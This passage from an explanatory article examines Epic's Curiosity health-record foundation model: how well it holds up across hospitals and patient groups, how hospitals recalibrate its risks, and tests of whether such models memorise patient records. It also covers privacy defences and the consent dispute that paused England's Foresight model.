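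The breadth of Cosmos is therefore a good reason to expect Curiosity to work at most contributing American hospitals. But it doesn't make up for care missing from the records, and we can't use it to determine which hospitals are exceptions or how performance will change over time. Epic could investigate much of this itself. It could publish results for each health system separately, if the de-identified records still show where patients received care. It could also train a smaller model without the records of 30 health systems and test it on their patients, or train one on records up to 2023 and test it on records from 2024.

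### Errors that averages hide

A model's predictions can be right on average but wrong for particular groups of patients, just as they can be wrong for particular hospitals. Suppose a model gives every patient a 10% risk, but half have a true risk of 5% and half 15%. Predicted and observed risk agree overall, but the model overestimates risk in the first group and underestimates it in the second.

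Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, developed a way to search for groups of patients whose predicted risks are too high or too low. They use a random forest (a collection of decision trees) to group patients who are similar in the features that predict the outcome. They then compare predicted and observed outcomes in each group, using patients who played no part in forming the groups. In synthetic data based on an algorithm that chose patients for extra care, they detected no overall error, but the predictions were too low for the sickest patients and too high for the others. For APACHE IVa, a score that predicts deaths in intensive care, predicted mortality was more than twice the observed rate in a low-risk group that contained half the stays.

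The method also separates two reasons why a model might do worse for, say, Black patients than for White patients. Black patients may more often belong to a medical group for which the model predicts poorly regardless of race, or the model may make different predictions for similar Black and White patients. Fixing the first problem requires better predictions for that medical group, while the second problem concerns race itself.

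Modenesi and colleagues require at least 100 patients in each group they compare, with at least 10 expected to have the outcome and at least 10 expected not to. For an outcome that affects 1% of patients, that means about 1,000 people in every group. A small hospital could check common outcomes such as readmission, but would have to pool its data with other hospitals to check rare diseases.

The new sepsis model's accuracy varied more with whether patients were admitted to hospital than with their race or sex. In Dutta and colleagues' test, its AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.92 for Black patients and 0.88 for White patients, but 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. The overall AUROC was much higher, at 0.89, because 68% of the encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home, and those patients are easy to rank below the ones who stay. Wong and colleagues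 likewise found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those associated with how common sepsis was in each group. ReClaim's performance clearly varied with age, with an average AUROC of 0.776 for people in their fifties and 0.663 for those in their nineties.

### Recalibrating at one hospital

A hospital can correct a model's percentages with Platt scaling, the method that Gao and colleagues used on RAVEN. One version converts each predicted risk *p* into a corrected risk *p′*:

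ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = a + b × ln(p/(1 − p))

The hospital collects predictions and outcomes for recent patients, chooses the values of *a* and *b* that fit them best, and checks the corrected predictions on later patients. Changing *a* moves all the risks up or down, while changing *b* spreads them out or draws them together. With *b* at 1 and *a* at −0.69, the correction halves the odds, so a predicted risk of 50% becomes 33% and 20% becomes 11%.

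A locally trained model still needs this step. Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 from their locally trained sepsis model does not mean a 60% risk. Among patients whose score reached 9 or more, 11.4% had sepsis.

Recalibration does not change how a model ranks patients, so it would not have fixed the first sepsis model at Michigan. A single recalibration curve for all patients also cannot remove opposite errors in different groups. In the example above, where everyone has a predicted risk of 10%, the average is already right, so the curve changes nothing. Separate curves for each group would help, but each requires enough patients from that group with known outcomes.

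A hospital can quickly run short of local records for recalibrating predictions of rare outcomes. Among 5,000 patients with a true average risk of 1%, about 50 will have the outcome, and chance alone could put the observed rate between about 0.7% and 1.3%. The hospital also has only its own records to calibrate against, so if they omit readmissions to other hospitals, the corrected risks will omit them too. It has to repeat the process as patients and treatments change.

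The formula fails when Curiosity predicts a risk of zero, because zero has no logarithm. A hospital could avoid this by adding a small amount to every count of simulated futures. For example, using (k + 0.5)/(n + 1) turns zero out of 60 into 0.8%. But every patient with a count of zero would still receive the same corrected risk, whether their true risk was one in 100 or one in 10,000.

### Testing a model that stays with its owner

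Access restrictions make Curiosity difficult to validate externally. Since February 2026, Epic has offered the first models to researchers at organisations that participate in Cosmos. An external test needs patients from institutions that contributed no training data. Most researchers with access therefore lack suitable patients, and researchers elsewhere who have them can't run the model.

A health system that joined Cosmos after Epic assembled the training data could test the current Curiosity model on its own patients before Epic trains the next version on their records. This would be external validation, although it would not test Curiosity on records from another company's software.

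Models are much easier to test when their developers share them. Because Stanford published its model, researchers in Toronto and Pavia could test it on their own patients and find its weaknesses. Singh drew a similar lesson from the first sepsis model and called for more open-source models that outsiders can validate and hospitals can switch off if they prove useless.

Some independent tests are possible even when a model's parameters are secret. Michigan could evaluate the first sepsis model because, as a customer, it had the model's scores and its own patients' outcomes. Modenesi and colleagues' method likewise needs only patients' features, predictions and outcomes. Contributing hospitals will be able to test Curiosity in the same way, but each hospital's results will mainly inform that hospital unless it publishes them. The first independent results for the sepsis model came three years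 after its release.

Epic could run Curiosity on records from other institutions and return the predictions, which would allow outside tests without releasing the model. Those institutions would have to convert their records into Curiosity's format and get permission to send them. Publishing the parameters would be simpler for researchers, but anyone could then search the model for details about the patients whose records were used to train it.

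## De-identified records and what a model remembers

The information anyone could find by searching a published model depends first on what the training records contain. Epic describes the records in Cosmos as de-identified, a term with a precise meaning in American law but not in European law.

### Records without names

Under HIPAA, the American health privacy law, a hospital can de-identify records in two ways. It can remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, addresses, record numbers and all dates more exact than a year. Or it can have an expert certify that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. Either way, HIPAA's privacy rule no longer covers the records.

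The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain has kept in its own law, uses two other terms, "pseudonymised" and "anonymous". Pseudonymised records have codes in place of names, and somebody separately keeps the information that links the codes to people. The GDPR still treats these records as personal data, although the EU's highest court ruled in 2025 that they might not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to link the codes to people. The GDPR doesn't cover anonymous records, in which nobody could identify a person by any means reasonably likely to be used. Britain's data protection regulator has warned against treating "de-identified" as another word for anonymous, according to ZME Science.

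Exact dates can identify a person in a database that contains no names. Suppose such a database covers 10 million people, of whom 50 break a wrist and 25 have their appendix removed on an average day. A man's colleague remembers that he broke his wrist on 14 March and had his appendix out on 2 September. If the two events are unrelated, the expected number of other people with both events on those dates is 50 × 25 / 10,000,000, or 0.000125. A matching record is therefore almost certainly his, and the colleague can read the rest of it, including any psychiatric diagnosis or HIV test. If the database gave only the years, about 17 other people would match.

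Curiosity's token sequences have rounded time gaps instead of calendar dates, so the man's two events might appear as three to six months apart. Epic also leaves out rare items. Nagarathnam and colleagues include a procedure only if it appears at least 10,000 times in the data, and treat drug doses that appear less often as missing.

Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* that this removes unusual events but not unusual combinations of common ones, which can still single out a patient after de-identification. An official at NHS England, which runs England's health service, conceded that the data used for the national Foresight model were so detailed that nobody could be completely certain a person couldn't be identified.

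### Searching the records and questioning the model

Only someone with access to the database can run the wrist and appendix search directly, because the trained model has no table of patients to search.

Curiosity-0826-4B is too small to contain a copy of its training data. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up about 9 gigabytes. Its designers aimed for a loss of about 1.0 nat (1.44 bits) per token on patients held out from training. At that rate, its 289 billion training tokens contain about 52 gigabytes of information that general patterns can't predict. The model could hold at most a sixth of this, and in practice much less, because it has to store the general patterns too. This limit doesn't rule out memorizing records from a small share of patients, and 1% of its training patients would be 1.7 million people.

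Researchers mainly test for two kinds of leak. In one, called a membership attack, an attacker tries to determine whether a person's record was in the training data, usually by checking whether the model assigns unusually high probabilities to the events in that record. The harm depends on the dataset. Membership in Curiosity's training data reveals little because it includes 172 million people, but membership in training data from a single addiction clinic would reveal the person's diagnosis.

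In an attribute attack, the attacker uses part of a person's record to try to make the model reveal a sensitive diagnosis. The attacker has to get that part from another source, such as an insurer's files or an old prescription list.

### Telling memory from a good guess

A model can correctly name a patient's diagnosis without having memorised anything. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) uses tuberculosis as an example. A model should suggest tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough. It should not suggest it for a 36-year-old with high blood pressure and knee pain merely because that patient's record in the training data included it.

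The most direct check is to run the same attack on patients whose records were never used in training. If the attack works equally well on both groups, its success doesn't depend on having a patient's record in the training data. Researchers can also change an identifying detail, such as the patient's age, and see whether the prediction disappears. A stricter method is to label each record A or B at random before training. Medical knowledge can't help predict the label, so a model that recovers it more often than chance must have retained something about individual patients.

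A model can harm a patient by correctly inferring a diagnosis. For example, an employer could use one to infer from an employee's prescriptions that the employee has HIV. Leaving the employee's record out of the training data would not prevent this, so the only protection is to control who uses the model.

### Memorisation tests on hospital records

Tonekaboni and colleagues tested EHRMamba2, which generates coded medical events. They chose it partly because it was trained on MIMIC-IV, which other researchers can obtain. They gave the model either a training patient's age alone or the first 10, 20 or 50 codes of the record, excluding any codes directly related to the sensitive condition. They flagged a patient if the condition appeared in more than 30% of the simulated futures. The last two columns of the table give results with 50 codes.

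| Condition | Patients who have it | AUROC, age only | AUROC, 50 codes | Patients flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease, such as HIV | 5% | 0.548 | 0.742 | 23 | 41% |
| Substance abuse | 7% | 0.622 | 0.751 | 162 | 58% |
| Mental illness | 6% | 0.604 | 0.724 | 202 | 72% |

The model flagged nobody when given only age, but found 2% to 11% of the patients with each condition when given 50 codes. This improvement doesn't show memorisation, because any good model predicts better with more history, and the table has no comparison group from outside the training data.

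Individual cases were also hard to interpret. One patient flagged for HIV had a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, which is a reasonable clue. Another patient, a 48-year-old with a history of falls, had come to the emergency department and gone home soon afterwards. Alcohol abuse appeared in 31% of the futures the model generated for that patient. Tonekaboni and colleagues counted this as a failure because they saw no relevant clue in the input, but doctors associate falls at that age with drinking.

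When the researchers changed the ages of two flagged patients, the model still predicted hepatitis C or alcohol abuse at similar ages, which suggests it had learned a general pattern rather than memorized those patients' records. A membership attack using 1,024 tokens of each record found no statistically significant difference between patients in the training data and others. Classifiers trained on the model's internal summaries of patients had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.57 for the sensitive conditions, which is close to guessing.

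Tonekaboni and colleagues also examined the patients who should be easiest to identify, including those with a diagnosis or procedure that appeared only once in the training data. Given the patient's age and that code, the model strongly indicated a sensitive condition in two cases, but the codes were for sedative dependence and a mild manic episode, which already revealed the condition. The model flagged no patients aged 85 or over.

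Stibbe and colleagues added the missing comparison group in tests published in November 2026. The model they tested had 49.5 million parameters and was trained on the records of 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients in the ETHOS format. For the attribute attack, they took 300 training patients and 300 others with a recorded diagnosis of depression. They gave the model the shortest opening of each record that matched no other patient in the training data. They generated 20 continuations of up to 1,000 tokens from each opening and counted how many included depression. For the membership test, they trained a second model on the same records with random A or B labels at the end.

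| Test, at the point where the model predicted new patients best | Training patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations with depression, patients who had it | 16.4% | 16.8% |
| Continuations with depression, patients who did not | 11.0% | 12.0% |
| AUROC for recovering the random label | 0.549 | 0.500 |
| AUROC for the label, small model trained on 1,000 patients | 1.000 | 0.500 |

The depression test found no leak. It could have missed leaks, because about a third of these patients had their first depression code more than 1,000 tokens into the record, too far in for many of the continuations to reach. The random labels revealed only weak memorisation. The last row shows that the method can detect strong memorisation, since the researchers deliberately trained that model until it fitted its 1,000 patients too closely.

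In a third test, the first model had to reproduce 100 tokens from the middle of a record, given up to 400 of the tokens before them. It got 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more tokens right for training patients than for others, and only when it was given at least 320 tokens. An attacker who already has 320 tokens of someone's record would gain very little.

Researchers have run similar tests on language models that process health records. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models (2025)* reports that Llemr, which answers questions about coded events from MIMIC-IV, leaks limited but measurable information about whether a record was in its training data.

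### A few exposed patients among many

An average can hide serious leaks. If a membership attack identified 1% of training patients perfectly and could only guess about the rest, its AUROC would be 0.505, which most researchers would call no leak. The depression test has the same weakness. If the model had fully memorised the diagnoses of 3 of the 300 training patients, the rate would have risen by less than one percentage point, well within the margin of error.

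In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (*Nature*, 2026), Knolle, Menten and colleagues ran membership attacks on models trained on seven medical datasets, including health records, and measured the risk to each patient separately. According to Nature Asia, the attacks made almost no errors for the most exposed patients. Larger models exposed more patients. Patients were more likely to be exposed if their disease, race, insurance or sex was rare in the data. Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought* reports that earlier studies had found such attacks no better than chance because they looked only at average risk.

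Stibbe and colleagues' random labels give some information about individuals. Among the 228,508 training patients, the model assigned more than a 75% probability to the correct label for one patient and to the wrong label for one other, so an attacker could confidently recover the labels of few if any patients. This is the most reassuring result so far for an EHR foundation model, although a random label at the end of a record may be harder for a model to memorize than an unusual diagnosis that affects the later entries.

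Memorisation can also affect a patient's care without any attacker. For each dataset in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients. They then compared predictions for each patient between models that had trained on that patient's earlier records and models that had not. On emergency department records from MIMIC-IV, training on a patient's earlier records significantly changed 2.25% of later predictions by a random forest and 0.12% of those by a neural network. The largest changes were 16.7 percentage points for the random forest and 10.2 for the neural network.

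Across the datasets, which also included electrocardiograms and chest X-rays, the models tended to predict that patients' health had not changed. They were better at recognising existing conditions but more likely to miss new ones. They missed only a modest number of diagnoses, and the researchers had deliberately selected many patients with new conditions.

These models were trained for specific diagnoses, so Curiosity may behave differently. But the finding still matters, because most patients at the contributing hospitals that will use Curiosity have earlier records in its training data, while Epic's published tests covered only held-out patients. Epic could check whether Curiosity's accuracy differs between the two groups on their later records.

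### Epic's assurance and the evidence for it

Epic vice president Rahul Shah said that Curiosity contains no identifiable personal information and that researchers can query it but cannot extract patient data, according to Epic's March 2026 summary of a *Nature Biotechnology* article (Epic, 2026).

The first claim is largely true in a narrow sense, because Curiosity's fixed vocabulary has no tokens for names or addresses, so the model can't generate them. But an attacker who already knows whose record they are completing doesn't need the model to supply the name. The second claim therefore needs separate evidence, and Epic has published none. Neither Waxler and colleagues nor Nagarathnam and colleagues report a memorisation test.

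Two comparisons with Stibbe and colleagues' model suggest that Curiosity-0826-4B memorised little about a typical patient. Curiosity-0826-4B has about 0.015 parameters per training token, compared with 0.17 for their model. It also went through its records fewer than three times, while the settings they list imply about 500 passes. Repetition is more of a concern for the first Curiosity model, which made about 12 passes. However, both Curiosity models are much larger than any EHR foundation model with a published memorisation test, and Curiosity-0826-4B has 87 times as many parameters as Stibbe and colleagues' model. Leakage from language models increases with model size and with repetition in the training data, according to a review of earlier work in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026).

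Luc Rocher, a data privacy researcher at Oxford, is far more cautious than Epic. According to ZME Science, he told *New Scientist* in comments about England's Foresight that building powerful generative models that protect patients' privacy is "an open, unsolved scientific problem". He argued that the detail that makes the records valuable for AI also makes them hard to anonymise, so such models should stay under strict NHS control.

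The tests on MIMIC-IV don't show the kind of leak that Rocher fears, but they don't support Epic's assurance either, because they cover a few attacks on small models and a better attack might succeed. Epic could test its claim more easily than anyone else, because it has 19 million held-out patients to compare with the training patients. It could run the depression test on Curiosity now, and train a smaller version with random labels.

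### Controlling access

The simplest defence is to keep the records and the model in a secure environment, where approved researchers work under supervision and can't take either away. NHS England did this with Foresight, and the cloud companies that supplied the computing power could not see the data, according to ZME Science. The arrangement protects against outsiders but not against an approved user who misuses their access. It also makes independent testing harder.

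Limiting the number of queries can stop someone from trying thousands of prompts, but it protects less against an attack on a single patient, because Curiosity generates 60 futures for an ordinary estimate of two-year disease risk. If a sensitive diagnosis appears in 30% of the futures, one normal request is enough to estimate that rate with a standard error of about six percentage points.

A stronger restriction is to return only the risk a doctor asked for and hide the simulated futures, but doctors and researchers could not then check whether those futures make medical sense. Hospitals could also accept queries only for patients in their care and log who asked, which would limit legitimate users less.

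### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect a trained model. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that are identical except that one includes a particular person. A training method *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. Suppose δ is negligible and an attacker starts out 50% sure that a person's data was used. With ε at 1, studying the model can make the attacker at most 73% sure. With ε at 10, the limit is above 99.99%, so the guarantee is very weak.

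Developers usually achieve differential privacy by capping each example's influence on each training step and adding random noise. The noise also hides real medical patterns, especially those that appear in few patients. *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (2025) tested models that assign diagnosis codes to clinical text. Without differential privacy, the model had an F1 score of 0.52. The best private model scored about 0.26 with ε at 2, and a more elaborate method recovered 63% of the non-private model's performance with ε at 6.

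Developers also have to choose whether to protect individual records or whole patients. If they protect each record at an ε of 1, the guarantee for a patient with 20 records can weaken to an ε of 20. In the memorisation bias study's tests on electrocardiograms, Knolle and colleagues found that earlier training still affected predictions when they protected individual records at an ε of 1. Protecting whole patients almost eliminated the effect on later records, even at an ε of 1,000, where the formal guarantee is practically meaningless.

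To protect whole patients, however, they kept only each patient's most recent training record. Discarding the earlier records would defeat the purpose of a model that learns from long histories. Applying the same protection to complete timelines would require a different method, and nobody has yet shown how much accuracy a model like Curiosity would lose as a result.

### Training without pooling the records

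In federated training, each hospital keeps its own records. A central server sends every hospital a copy of the model, and each hospital trains its copy on its own records and returns the new parameters. The server averages the parameters, giving more weight to hospitals with more data, and sends the averaged model back for the next round.

In August 2026, Burkhart and colleagues tested this on 122,251 hospital stays involving intensive care at the University of Chicago, Northwestern Medicine and the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC-IV data. They trained models with 76.9 million parameters and used their representations to predict 12 outcomes, such as death or the need for a ventilator, after the first 24 hours. The table shows average AUROC. The federated results use a version of averaging that carries part of each round's change into the next.

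| Test hospital | Local training | Pooled records | Federated training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 0.770 | 0.790 | 0.771 |
| Northwestern | 0.794 | 0.802 | 0.792 |
| Boston | 0.798 | 0.808 | 0.790 |

Federated training did almost as well as pooling the data, but barely better than these hospitals could do alone. When a hospital had only a few examples of its own, a federated model from the other two hospitals usually did better than a local one, but local models became competitive after about 3,000 examples. Five to ten rounds were enough, so hospitals would not need to exchange parameters constantly. The averaging method mattered far more, and one alternative lowered AUROC by 0.13 to 0.17 compared with pooling.

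Federated training reduces the risk that a thief or careless employee will expose everyone's records, because no single database holds them all. The model still poses a risk because it has learned from all the same patients. The parameters that hospitals exchange might also leak information, and Burkhart and colleagues did not report testing them with privacy attacks. Hospitals could add differential privacy, but the noise would also reduce accuracy.

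### Removing a patient after training

Deleting a person's record from the database doesn't change a model already trained on it. To remove the record's influence, a developer can delete it and retrain the model from scratch. ZME Science describes removal from a trained model as impossible, which is true of finding and erasing one patient's contribution directly, because training spreads it across parameters that every other patient also affects.

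For Curiosity-0826-4B, this would take about 3.1 × 10<sup>22</sup> calculations, or about 22,000 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor running at 40% of its top speed. With 1,000 processors, it would take less than a day. Epic could not reasonably do this for every request, but it could collect requests and exclude those patients from the next version. Any hospital that had fine-tuned the old model would also have to replace its own copy.

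Faster methods, known as machine unlearning, adjust the existing parameters to make the model behave as if it had never been trained on the record. The membership tests are reassuring because attacks can barely tell whether a patient was in the training data, but that also makes unlearning hard to check, since the same attacks can't confirm that an adjustment has removed a patient's influence.

De-identification is another obstacle to removing a patient's data, because a developer can't leave out a record without knowing which one it is. To make removal possible, someone has to keep a link between the patient and the record, which makes the data less anonymous. Excluding patients before training is much easier, if they know about the project and have a way to refuse.

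## Permission to train on patients' records

A project can protect patients' privacy, so that nobody can learn about them from the records or the model, without having permission to use the records from the patients or someone entitled to decide for them. For example, a model that has memorised nothing may still have been trained on records that doctors supplied for a different purpose. Permission doesn't guarantee privacy either, since a model may reveal the diagnosis of a patient who agreed to the training.

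Early discussion of England's national Foresight model was mostly about privacy. Omid Rohanian, an engineering researcher at Oxford, included privacy, fairness, transparency and accuracy in his list of the project's challenges for the Science Media Centre, but not permission to train on patients' records. An objection about permission stopped the project a few weeks later.

### A COVID-19 project with wider aims

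Researchers at University College London and King's College London announced the national model in May 2025. They trained it inside NHS England's Secure Data Environment on coded records such as hospital admissions, diagnoses, medications and vaccinations. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the data ran from November 2018 to December 2023 and covered about 57 million people and over 10 billion events of more than 40,000 types. The developers' poster, *Foresight-SDE* (Ellershaw, Tomlinson and colleagues), gives 51 million patients and 13 billion events, and neither source explains the difference.

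The dispute was about records from general practitioners (GPs), the family doctors with whom nearly everyone in England is registered. The health service began collecting these records nationally in 2020 to help respond to the pandemic. In a July 2025 complaint about Foresight, the campaign group medConfidential (2025) said the collection contained the entire coded GP history of every patient who had not opted out. A research consortium brought together by the British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre had access to the data under an agreement for COVID-19 research, and Foresight was one of its projects.

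The developers acknowledged this limit. The British Heart Foundation's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* describes the model as "currently restricted to COVID-related research" and says the researchers were exploring how to expand its scope. Their stated aims were already broader, and Ellershaw and colleagues list forecasting demand for care, sorting patients by risk and imitating clinical trials. HDR UK, the research institute that includes the Data Science Centre, mentions developing "UK Sovereign foundation models" in its register of data uses.

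A purpose limit is fairly easy to apply to an ordinary study. A team that wants to know whether COVID-19 raises the risk of stroke needs data on infections, strokes and a few risk factors, and a reviewer can refuse the rest. A foundation model has no set question, so the reviewer has no obvious reason to exclude anything. A model that has learned to predict heart attacks after COVID-19 can also predict them in people who never caught it. Limiting researchers to COVID-19 questions after training doesn't change what the model has learned.

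NHS England describes the aim as predicting health outcomes "following the COVID-19 pandemic". If that counts as COVID-19 research, so would a study of almost any illness since 2020, because the pandemic affected most kinds of care through delayed operations and missed diagnoses as well as infections. Limiting the use of records to COVID-19 research would then exclude very little.

### What the GPs had reviewed

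GPs have more standing to object than outside critics. Under British law, each practice is the data controller for its patients' records, so its partners decide how to share them and are legally accountable for the decision (Ali, 2026, *Data sovereignty and stewardship*).

In May 2025, the joint GP computing committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners wrote to NHS England to question whether Foresight was lawful, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns*. David Wrigley of the British Medical Association said the committee had not known that researchers were training an AI model on GP records collected to study COVID-19, Digital Health News reports in *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025). The committee asked NHS England to pause the work and refer itself to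 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator. NHS England had paused the project by early June, and its data protection officer began a review.

NHS England defended itself partly on privacy grounds, which don't answer the committee's complaint. It pointed to the secure environment and said that NHS staff checked all results before release to make sure nobody could identify a patient from them.

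NHS England's other argument did concern permission. It said that the GP Profession Advisory Group, which includes members from the same two doctors' organisations, had reviewed the data sharing agreement. But NHS England minutes quoted by medConfidential show that the group discussed the agreement in June 2020 and July 2021, before Foresight began in 2023. This weakens the argument, because GP representatives could have reviewed the agreement without hearing of Foresight, and so both sides' statements can be true.

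The consortium's own board approved individual projects. The Data Science Centre involved members of the public in these approvals, so some patients had a say, but a few volunteers can't consent on behalf of 57 million people. medConfidential searched the published minutes of the GP group and of NHS England's data advisory group and found no record of a review of Foresight before its launch.

medConfidential is a party to the dispute, but NHS England's own actions support its account of the approval process. According to the June 2025 minutes of NHS England's Advisory Group for Data (2025), NHS England had already told the researchers to start no new projects under the agreement. It also promised to bring the projects still under review to the advisory group and to make such work more visible to GPs. A week later the group declined to support most of those projects, medConfidential says.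 Foresight might still have passed such a review, but the consortium's approval was clearly no substitute for one.

It is harder to say whether the training broke the law. British data protection law limits the use of personal data for new purposes, but it generally treats research as compatible with the original purpose if there are suitable safeguards. That helps the researchers, but they are still bound by the terms of the data sharing agreement, and doctors still have a separate duty of confidentiality.

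These limits on purpose don't apply to anonymous records, so whether the law permits training depends partly on whether patients can be identified from the records. The Foresight records had pseudonyms in place of names. The British Heart Foundation's chief scientific officer called them "anonymous patient data" and a government minister called them "anonymised", but medConfidential cites ICO guidance that pseudonymised data is still personal.

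### The project's status in late 2026

The project does not appear to have restarted. NHS England describes it as "currently paused" on a page last edited in July 2025. The ICO has published no ruling on whether the training was lawful. In September 2025 it released only part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight, in response to information request *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025).

The researchers posted a preprint in August 2026. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) says that the preprint contains no results from the secure environment, because before the pause the team had not asked NHS staff to check any for release. It also says that nobody has submitted the project for approval since, and that the investigation's report does not seem to be public. If this is right, outsiders have no evidence of how well the national model works.

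### Which records the opt-outs kept out

Patients in England can opt out of some uses of their records in two ways. With a GP opt-out (or type 1 opt-out), a patient tells their practice not to share their records for purposes other than their care. The national data opt-out is meant to stop the use of confidential patient information for research and planning across the health service.

The pandemic collection left out the GP records of people with a GP opt-out. It did not apply the national opt-out, under an exception that medConfidential accepts was legitimate for pandemic work. If Foresight was not pandemic work, the exception did not cover it.

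A patient with a GP opt-out could therefore keep their GP's diagnosis of depression out of the training data, but not the hospital's record of an overdose. A patient with only the national opt-out could not keep out either record. The national opt-out also doesn't apply to data that NHS England classes as anonymous, so ending the pandemic exception would not necessarily have protected these patients. Opting out now would not remove anyone from the model already trained.

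### The case for including everyone

The developers' main argument is that a model can't learn about patients who are missing from its training data. In Digital Health News' *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes* (2025), lead researcher Chris Tomlinson said that national data represents minority groups and people with rare diseases, whom research often leaves out. If a disease affects one person in 100,000, a database of 57 million people should contain about 570 cases. The first Foresight model used records from 811,336 patients, which would contain about eight cases.

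Losing a random 5% of patients would matter little, since 570 cases would become about 540. The greater concern is that people who opt out may differ from those who stay. Suppose 1,000 people have a disease: 200 have a severe form with a 40% risk of hospital admission, and 800 have a mild form with a 10% risk, so the average risk is 16%. If half of the severe patients opt out, the average among those who remain is about 13%. A model can still learn the correct risk for each form if the records show which form a patient has. If they don't, it will give everyone with the disease a risk of about 13% instead of 16%, and adding patients from a population with the same pattern of opt-outs won't correct the error.

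This is a good argument for wide coverage, but the British Heart Foundation overstates the benefit when it says that including the whole population allows "unbiased predictions". If doctors diagnose a disease late in one ethnic group, the whole population's records will contain those late diagnoses. Richard Dobson, another lead researcher, called the pilot's data "broad but shallow" because it lacked blood tests, scans and clinicians' notes. Those details may matter most for rare diseases, which codes often describe poorly.

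The argument shows that researchers need the records, but it doesn't show that anyone had agreed to provide them. A strong need is a reason to ask for approval, and medConfidential itself says the project "could have been done safely" through the agreed process.

### The case for keeping to the original purpose

GPs supplied these records in an emergency, when officials had good reason to relax the usual scrutiny. If records collected in an emergency can later be used to train a general model without a new decision, doctors and patients have less reason to cooperate in the next one. Kamila Hawthorne, who chaired the Royal College of General Practitioners, told Pulse in *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* that patients must be able to trust that nobody uses their data beyond what they have permitted. She said a lack of trust would undermine advances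 in AI.

Some evidence from another project suggests that mistrust leads people to withdraw their data. In September 2026 James Frith, the health innovation minister, told MPs that distrust of Palantir, an American company that supplies software for NHS data, was driving patients to opt out. There had been roughly 60,000 more opt-outs in four months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out*). That is about 0.1% of 57 million people, too few to distort a national model unless they are concentrated in particular groups. The increase may also have causes other than mistrust. NHS England has apologised for a published assessment of another data system, which wrongly said that only its own staff could see directly identifiable patient data, when some suppliers also had access.

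Patients who withhold information from their doctors would do more damage than patients who opt out. Researchers can count opt-outs and may be able to adjust for them, but when a patient hides a drinking problem, the record still looks complete and the doctor may treat them wrongly. None of the evidence here shows how often data sharing leads patients to withhold information.

Developers want to avoid opt-outs because missing patients can bias a model, but ignoring patients' refusals may lead more people to use the GP opt-out, which does remove their records. A project that tells patients about its plans and respects their choices will lose some records at the start but may keep more in the long run.

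### English, American and European rules

In the United States, the Foresight dispute would probably have had no legal basis. HIPAA lets hospitals de-identify records without asking patients and doesn't restrict what anyone does with the de-identified records. For example, *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes a model pretrained on data from TriNetX, a commercial database of about 75 million patients. The study didn't need patients' consent because an expert had certified the data as de-identified, most recently in December 2020. The expert had to assess the risk that patients could be identified, but didn't have to consider whether they would approve of the project.

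American researchers can also use identifiable records without consent if an ethics board agrees. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, used such records from Mass General Brigham to build a model that simulates intensive care patients. The health system's board approved the study and waived consent. HIPAA allows a waiver if the risk to privacy is minimal and the research would be impracticable without the waiver. A board therefore considers the project's purpose, a review that HIPAA does not require for de-identified records.

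The European Union has chosen a third approach in the European Health Data Space, a 2025 regulation. Its rules on secondary use (any use beyond a patient's own care) mostly apply from March 2029. A health data access body in each country will issue permits. Permits can cover training and testing AI, but the regulation bans uses such as advertising and setting insurance premiums. Hospitals must supply the data that a permit covers. Researchers must work in a secure environment and can take out only results that contain no personal data. They can use pseudonymised records only if anonymous ones would not be enough.

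Patients can opt out without giving a reason, although countries may make exceptions for some public-interest work. An opt-out applies only to permits issued after it, so a model developed under an earlier permit could still train on that patient's records.

| | England | United States, de-identified records | European Health Data Space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves a project | NHS England, with advice from expert groups | Whoever holds the data | A national access body |
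| Whether patients can refuse | Yes, but both opt-outs have gaps | HIPAA gives them no right to | Yes, with some exceptions |
| Limits on purpose | The terms of each agreement | None in HIPAA, though contracts may add some | A legal list, plus the terms of each permit |

The European rules would have settled some open questions about Foresight, including who had to approve it and whether AI training was an acceptable use in principle. They would not have allowed researchers to use a permit for COVID-19 research to train a general model. Applicants must also describe their purpose in detail, which is difficult when nobody has yet chosen the model's tasks. It is not yet known how broad a purpose the access bodies will accept.

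### Who controls Cosmos

Curiosity's training data comes from Cosmos, a database that health systems decide whether to join. Health systems also elect the council that advises Epic on running the database, and patients have no vote. If the records meet HIPAA's standard for de-identification, as Epic's description implies, the law doesn't require a health system to ask its patients or let them refuse, though a hospital could still offer an opt-out.

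Hospitals must contribute data to use the tools built on Cosmos, or to use the Curiosity models for research. This is a reasonable arrangement between hospitals, because the database would not exist if they all waited for others to contribute. But it also gives them a reason to join that has little to do with whether their patients would agree. Once Epic builds Curiosity into its software in 2027, a hospital that declines to share its records may have to do without the model.

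The rule also excludes people who might examine Curiosity most critically, such as patient groups and researchers at universities without a participating hospital. A health system that left Cosmos could stop sending new records, but Curiosity would keep what it had learned from the old ones.

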